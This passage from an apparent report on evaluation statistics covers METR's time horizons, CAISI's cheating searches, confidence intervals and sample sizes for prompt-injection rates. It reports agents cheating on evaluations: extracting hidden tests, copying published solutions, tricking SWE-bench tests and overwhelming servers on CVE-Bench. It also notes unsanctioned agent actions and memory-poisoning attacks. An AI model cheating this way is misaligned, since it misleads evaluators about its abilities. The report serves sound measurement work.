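Under ordinary instructions, the choice of rule changes Qwen's score by up to 72 points. The 17.5% score greatly understates its ability, because an agent that copies a solution may well have been able to write one. With the added instruction, the three rules agree to within 7 points. Preventing the exploits was much more informative than any way of counting them afterwards, although the judges' figures overstate how well the instruction worked. The researchers read some of the runs that had both the instruction and network access, and found successful exploits in 33% of them, while the judges found them in only 10%.

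METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, met the same problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information about hidden tests or found source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software.

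| Runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each rule assumes something different about how the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. The first assumes it would have failed every time, and the third assumes it would have succeeded every time. Discarding the runs assumes it would have done about as well as on other tasks of similar length. That would be reasonable if cheating were spread evenly across tasks, but discarding left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

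The interval of 5 to 40 hours excludes both of the other estimates. A confidence interval reflects only chance variation under one counting rule, not doubt about the rule itself. The 11.3-hour estimate is not a safe lower bound either, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success. Repeating the tasks under the same conditions would not resolve this uncertainty, since the model would presumably keep cheating. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, so clearer rules might help, as they did for Qwen.

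METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities that METR tracks as getting harder to measure.

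Excluding failed human attempts can also distort results. METR usually estimates a task's length from the average time of the people who completed it, leaving out those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%, probably because people who fail would have needed longer, so leaving them out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An exclusion that affects old and new models alike can therefore badly distort the estimated level while barely changing the trend.

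### What CAISI found in its transcripts

CAISI searched records of its past evaluations for cheating, using a language model to flag suspicious runs and people to confirm each successful case. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that cheating produced a passing result in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Some agents found published solutions to the puzzles on the internet. CAISI confirmed three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for any other model.

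On SWE-bench Verified, agents looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of runs and tricked the tests in 0.2%. All five cases of tricking the tests came from o4-mini, which ran once on each of 498 tasks, so its own rate was 1.0%. Correcting for these cases would lower its score by one point, which is less than the typical run-to-run variation on the benchmark.

Cheating mattered more on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where an agent has to attack a server through a particular known vulnerability. In at least 4.8% of runs, the agent achieved the required effect another way, usually by overwhelming the server. The benchmark has only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them. Discarding only the runs that used a loophole would make the comparison between models uneven, because their other runs on the same tasks would still count. It is fairer to fix the affected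 tasks and rerun them for every model, or to drop them for all models.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. For example, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly. CAISI also warns that its search tool may have missed some cheating. People checked the successes that the tool flagged, which removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cases, so the percentages are lower bounds.

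### Rules for exclusions and outcomes

Evaluators should decide before the first run which runs they will exclude and what counts as an exploit. A good exclusion rule depends on a cause outside the agent's control, such as an error code from the service, and applies whether or not the run succeeded. Evaluators can check an exclusion by asking whether they would still make it if the run had had the opposite outcome. If the program repeats failed runs automatically, the same rule should govern the repeats for every model.

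Evaluators can't foresee every failure. Erdem could hardly have planned for an outage during a seven-hour batch. The evaluator can then add a rule afterwards, say so, and report the result with and without it. If the rule changes the conclusion, as it changes the order of Claude and Gemini, readers need to know that.

The published counts should let readers calculate the rate under a different rule. For Claude, four numbers are enough: 100 runs kept, 58 without a service error, three that succeeded despite an error, and 39 that failed after one. The paper should also report how many runs were deleted and repeated. Readers can then calculate the best and worst cases for the missing results, as in the study of prompt wording. When judges or researchers classify outcomes, the paper should report how often they disagreed and how it treated split verdicts. *Shortcutting the Fix* reports both.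 It records an attempt when three verdicts all differ, and it counts a judge's unreadable answer, which occurred in fewer than 0.6% of cases, as finding no attempt.

Evaluators should read transcripts before interpreting a surprising outcome. Reading almost any of the 42 supposed refusals would have exposed Erdem's error. But evaluators who read only surprising runs will correct only the mistakes that contradict their expectations, so they should also read a random sample of the other runs. If they read 60 and find no misclassified outcomes, they can be fairly confident that fewer than about 5% of those other runs are misclassified. That is good enough for an exploitation rate near 50%. For an agent with a rate of 1%, it could still mean that most exploits went unnoticed, so the evaluator would need to read several hundred.

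## How evaluators plan and report repeated runs

Official guidance on repeating runs appeared in 2026, but most of it deals with tests that have no attacker. In January, CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 for public comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers automated benchmark tests of language models and AI agents, from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. A hijacking benchmark such as AgentDojo fits that format, but the draft concentrates on what models can do. Its introduction mentions robustness only as another property to which many of its practices apply.

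Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repetition to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. In their study of 14 models, they ran each task five times. Five runs per task are enough to show how consistent an agent is overall, but too few to rule out occasional failures on a particular task. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing in all five runs.

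The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance recommends several trials per task, a power analysis to choose the number of tasks, and a standard error or interval with every result, but it sets no minimum number of trials. It excludes red-team tests, agent evaluations and tests of how models tend to behave, so it doesn't cover hijacking tests or studies of whether agents cheat. The network says many of its practices carry over to agents, and it refers readers to AI 800-2 and METR's protocol for the rest.

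A third document, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), covers the statistics. It separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions, the same distinction drawn earlier between "these 50 tasks" and "tasks in general". Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. NIST's data come from 22 models on three question-and-answer benchmarks and include no agents under attack, but the methods also apply to exploitation rates because they work for any yes-or-no outcome.

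### What counts as one observation

Before calculating an interval, an evaluator has to decide whether to count actions or runs. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 122 runs. The actions occurred in 10 of those runs, so the share of runs with an unsanctioned action was about 8%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 4.5% to 14.4%. Dividing actions by runs instead gives 0.16 actions per run, which a reader could mistake for an exploitation rate of 16%.

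If the 19 actions had been independent, they would have been spread over about 18 runs rather than 10. This suggests that an agent that has taken one such action is more likely to take another in the same run, or that some tasks tend to lead to several. Either way, treating the actions as 19 independent observations would overstate the evidence. The number of actions is still worth publishing, because an agent that oversteps four times in one run may do more damage than one that oversteps once.

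Evaluators also need to choose the denominator carefully. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker can corrupt an agent's long-term memory so that the agent later makes a bad decision. They counted only questions on which the agent had chosen correctly both with an empty memory and with a clean one. This keeps many ordinary mistakes out of the attack success rate. But each model then has its own set of questions, so they warn against reading the rates as a direct safety ranking. They publish the share of questions that qualified, which lets readers see how different the sets are.

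Random variation can still affect such a rate. Suppose an agent picks the right action 80% of the time, whatever is in its memory, and otherwise picks the one the attacker wants. If each check uses a single run, 64% of questions qualify. The agent would then choose the attacker's action on 20% of those questions, so the test would report a 20% attack success rate for an attack that has no effect. Rerunning the clean condition on the qualifying questions would reveal this, because it would also give 20%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind, a null test that compares two samples from the same model.

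### Clustered errors and the bootstrap

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies standard methods for grouped data to language-model tests. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends reporting a standard error with every score and adjusting it when questions come in related groups. The adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and from 0.86% to 1.62% on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages.

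Repeated runs of one task also form a group. When every task has the same number of runs, the clustered standard error for tasks in general is the standard deviation of the per-task averages divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Evaluators often seem to skip this calculation. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

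The bootstrap reaches a similar answer by simulation. From a benchmark with 50 tasks, a computer draws 50 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs from each. It calculates the exploitation rate for that sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates is the interval. The computer has to draw whole tasks because drawing single runs would treat runs of the same task as independent. Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated.

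Both methods need many tasks with exploits in them. In the computer-use test of Opus 5 described earlier, one of 14 scenarios produced all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. For that test, the methods give these intervals around the average rate of 0.54%.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Wilson, treating all attempts as independent | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| Clustered standard error | −0.5% to 1.6% |
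| Bootstrap over scenarios | 0% to 1.6% |

The first interval is far too narrow to describe scenarios in general, and the second includes impossible negative rates. The bootstrap interval avoids negative rates, but its upper limit is probably too low. With one vulnerable scenario in 14, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of vulnerable scenarios reaches 34%. If a third of scenarios were exploited in 7.5% of attempts, as this one was, the average rate across all scenarios would be about 2.5%. If no attempt had succeeded, every bootstrap sample would have contained zero exploits, and the interval would have run from 0% to 0%.

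Bowyer and colleagues wrote *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* for such small samples. Their simulations, described earlier, showed that the clustered correction also fails when data are scarce. Their advice conflicts with Miller's less than the title suggests, because Miller assumes many questions and suggests at least 1,000 for a new test. Tests of agents under attack seldom have that many scenarios, so evaluators should usually follow Bowyer and colleagues.

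### How a hierarchical model borrows strength

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious method for small samples. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, which maintains Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations. Inspect's "epochs" setting determines how many times each task runs. According to the institute's *HiBayES* page, the accompanying software is built for Inspect's logs.

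Suppose that several agents face the same attacks several times each, with reasoning mode on and off. The analysis begins with an equation for p, the probability that a given run ends in an exploit:

logit(p) = μ + agent effect + condition effect + task effect

The logit of p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The logit can take any value, so adding effects never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. If μ is −3 and all the effects are zero, p is 4.7%. A condition effect of +1 raises p to 11.9%.

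With this equation alone, the estimate for a task with three runs would use only those three runs. The hierarchical model also assumes that the task effects come from a shared bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Fitting the model estimates σ from all the tasks together. When tasks are alike, σ is small and each task's estimate moves close to the average, but when they differ a lot, σ is large and each estimate depends mostly on the task's own runs. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or borrowing strength.

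A simpler version with a beta distribution shows the arithmetic. Take tasks with an average exploitation rate of 20% and an intraclass correlation of 0.25, as in the earlier 50-task example. The estimate for a task with c exploits in m runs is then

(0.6 + c) / (3 + m)

This method in effect adds three runs with an average result to each task. A task with no exploits in five runs gets an estimate of 7.5% instead of 0%, and a task with exploits in all five gets 70% instead of 100%. After 50 runs without an exploit, the estimate is 1.1%, because the task's own runs far outnumber the three added ones.

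Finally, a Bayesian analysis needs a prior, a statement of which values of μ, σ and the effects are plausible before seeing the data. The analysis produces a 95% credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability if the equation and the priors are right. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

Assuming a shared distribution can overstate the exploitation rate for tasks with no observed exploits if some tasks are immune to the attack. In the 50-task example, half of the tasks were immune and the attack worked 40% of the time on the others. Tasks with no exploits in five runs would have an average true rate of 2.9%, not the estimated 7.5%. A normal distribution on the logit scale has the same weakness, since it allows very resistant tasks but not immune ones.

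The equation also assumes that a condition shifts every task by the same amount on the logit scale. Reasoning mode made Claude Opus 4.8 safer in coding but easier to hijack in the browser, so a single reasoning effect would be near zero and wouldn't describe either surface. The analyst can add a separate effect for each surface, but the equation doesn't include these by default. And if a service outage spoils ten runs in a row, those runs aren't independent unless the equation includes an effect for the outage.

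Priors matter most when there are few groups. Luettgau and colleagues illustrate their method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly. Those rates are 1.8 apart on the logit scale, yet the published prior implies standard deviations of about 0.1 between such domains. The data easily outweigh the prior here because there are 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers, but with only ten answers in each domain, the prior would pull both estimates to nearly the same value. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating from the prior before the analysis, which is a sensible way to catch this problem.

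Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is less sensible. It requires the narrower interval to lie wholly inside the wider one. Suppose attackers succeed against one agent in 40 of 2,000 runs and against another in 1 of 20. The Wilson intervals are 1.5% to 2.7% and 0.9% to 23.6%. Under the rule, the agents would count as equally safe, although the second has been tested only 20 times and could be several times as exploitable. A better procedure is to choose the largest difference that would be unimportant and check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit in both directions. *A Calibrated Instrument* sets such bounds in advance.

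NIST's AI 800-3 uses closely related mixed models. NIST found that they gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions, some of which the analyst can check. Mixed models can also reveal differences between tests with similar average scores. The AI models tested averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies, but they were more consistent from one attempt to the next on the table questions.

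For one average over a hundred or more tasks, a clustered standard error is usually enough, and it is much harder to get wrong than a hierarchical model. A hierarchical model is worth the extra work when the evaluator wants estimates for many cells with little data in each, such as the 48 combinations in the study of poisoned repositories. Luettgau and colleagues demonstrated their hierarchical model on an agent benchmark with ten repeats per task but no attacker. An evaluator who uses the method to estimate hijacking rates should report how much the estimates change under a different prior and when the model treats immune tasks as a separate group.

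### How many runs, on how many tasks

The number of runs follows from the difference an evaluator wants to detect. By the earlier formula for comparing two models, distinguishing an exploitation rate of 5% from one of 2% with 80% power takes

(2.8/0.03)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 585

independent runs per agent. Fisher's exact test, which is stricter with rare events, takes about 650. Distinguishing 20% from 10% takes only about 200, and distinguishing 5% from 4% takes more than 6,700.

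Testing both agents on the same tasks can lower these numbers, as noted earlier, because much of a task's difficulty cancels out of the difference. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, also recommends comparing outcomes item by item. Miller gives the number of tasks as

n = (2.8/Δ)² × ( ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B )

Here Δ is the difference to detect, and ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two agents' true rates. σ_A² and σ_B² are the agents' average within-task variances, and K_A and K_B are their numbers of runs per task.

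Suppose one task in ten is vulnerable, and the attack works on those tasks 50% of the time against agent A and 20% of the time against agent B, but never on the rest. The averages are again 5% and 2%, while ω² is 0.0081, σ_A² is 0.025 and σ_B² is 0.016.

| Runs per task with each agent | Tasks needed | Total runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 429 | 429 |
| 2 | 250 | 500 |
| 5 | 143 | 715 |
| 10 | 107 | 1,070 |
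| Unlimited | 71 | Unlimited |

With one run per task, the paired design needs about a quarter fewer runs than two separate samples. McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, uses only the tasks on which the agents differ. Of 429 tasks, about 17 would end in an exploit only with agent A and about 4 only with agent B, so the test would use about 21.

The table also shows when to buy more tasks and when to buy more runs. If the tasks already exist, spreading the runs over as many of them as possible is cheapest. If somebody has to write each scenario by hand, repeats become attractive. The most economical number of runs per task is the square root of

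(cost of a new task / cost of running it once with each agent) × (σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω²

In the example, the second factor is about 5. If writing a scenario takes as much of the budget as running it 20 times with both agents, the best number of runs per task is √(20 × 5), or ten.

Reliably detecting this difference for tasks in general takes at least 71 tasks, however many times each is run, so a suite of 40 scenarios is too small. The suite could still detect the difference on its own 40 scenarios, because the term ω² then drops out and about 360 runs per agent, or nine per scenario, are enough. That may be all a developer needs to check whether a patch helped on its regression tests.

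These calculations require variances that evaluators don't know before the test. Miller suggests estimating them from earlier data with many runs per question. *evalci* (2026), a software library, can instead simulate the test with an assumed correlation between the two agents. Running the calculation with both an optimistic and a pessimistic guess takes little effort and helps guard against a wrong guess.

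Tuning prompts or settings also uses up tasks. NAAIMES advises evaluators who tune to do it on 70% to 80% of the tasks and report results on the rest. With 100 tasks, that might leave 25 for the final test, and if none of those 25 runs contains an exploit, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the exploitation rate is still 14%. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks matters more. For a rare exploit, it seems wiser to keep most of the tasks for the final test.

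### Stopping early

Some evaluators decide the number of runs as they go. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding runs until the interval narrows to a width chosen in advance. This is safer than stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant. Five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold would raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%.

Stopping once the interval is narrow enough has a weakness when exploits are rare, because the interval is narrowest when none have been seen. If the target is a Wilson interval 10 points wide, an evaluator who has seen no exploits stops after 35 runs. With a true rate of 5%, that happens in one experiment out of six, and the report would then give a rate of 0%. The interval would still include the true rate, since it reaches almost 10%, but the 0% estimate would not be much use.

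*Don't Pass@k* also advises declaring a difference only when two intervals don't overlap. For two equally precise 95% intervals, this requires a p-value below about 0.006 rather than the usual 0.05, so many real differences would go unreported. Computing an interval for the difference itself avoids this problem.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a good way to test a stopping rule. The evaluator completes all 2,000 trials, notes where the rule would have stopped, and compares the conclusions from the shortened data with those from the full data, task by task. This test requires running every trial, so it makes sense as an occasional check on a rule the evaluator will use many times.

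### What a published prompt-injection rate should come with

Reporting still lags behind the methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes giving no measure of uncertainty as part of the status quo in AI evaluation. Published intervals may also measure the wrong uncertainty. Those from the Gray Swan competition, for example, were calculated as if tens of thousands of related attempts were independent.

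Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 is fairly informative among the published tests of released models, because readers can use its counts for each surface to calculate an interval for the share of broken scenarios. They can't do this with CAISI's post on 25 attempts.

The card would be more useful with a short table of the number of successes in each scenario, which would reveal nothing about the attacks. The clustered and bootstrap intervals above could be computed only because all the computer-use successes happened to fall in one scenario. For the browser test, the card doesn't show how the about 48 successes were spread over the 11 scenarios.

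Anthropic measured the rates for OpenAI and Meta models in its card, so they are not evidence of what those companies test or disclose. Press comparisons of developers' own figures need checking against the cards, especially for the surface, the safeguards and the number of attempts. Opus 5 alone had rates of 0.2%, 2.0% and 3.70%, depending on the test and the number of attempts, and any of these could appear in a headline as "the" prompt-injection rate.

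### When one run per task is enough

Repeated runs use money that could pay for other tests. Luettgau and colleagues note that solving a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. At $100 per task, one pass through 500 tasks costs $50,000 and five passes cost $250,000. An evaluator with a limited budget may reasonably test a second attack method or safeguard setting instead of making four more passes with the first.

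Running many tasks once each can also reveal behavior that repeating fewer tasks might miss. In a search for cheating published by NIST, CAISI ran o4-mini once on each of 498 programming tasks and found five on which the model tricked the tests. Running 50 randomly chosen tasks ten times each would have taken about as many runs, but there was a 59% chance that those 50 would have included none of the five.

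Single runs also work well for early screening. If attacks on an agent succeed 20% of the time on average, one run on each of 20 randomly chosen tasks has a 99% chance of producing at least one exploit. A developer who sees several exploits can start fixing the agent at once, and a precise rate would add little.

The Princeton researchers object that a single run can considerably overestimate or underestimate performance, so it should not be presented as establishing reliable capability. They are right about small benchmarks and individual tasks, but the objection is much weaker for an average over several hundred varied tasks, because chance mostly evens out. CAISI's single pass was enough to find that o4-mini sometimes tricks the tests, but not to show that GPT-5 is less inclined to do so. CAISI found five cases for o4-mini and none for GPT-5 in 498 tasks, a difference with a p-value of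 about 0.06.

A two-stage design keeps most of the task coverage. The evaluator runs every task once, then repeats both the tasks that ended in an exploit and a random sample of the others. The sample is needed because a single pass misses many vulnerable tasks, as in the 50-task example.

Evaluators need to report the attack's success rate on repeat runs separately from its rate on the first pass. In that example, the first pass would flag about ten tasks, and the attack would work on only about four of them the second time. If the developer had switched on a new safeguard between the two runs, it would appear to have stopped six of the ten attacks, even if it did nothing. Rerunning the flagged tasks both with and without the safeguard would show how much of the drop was due to chance.
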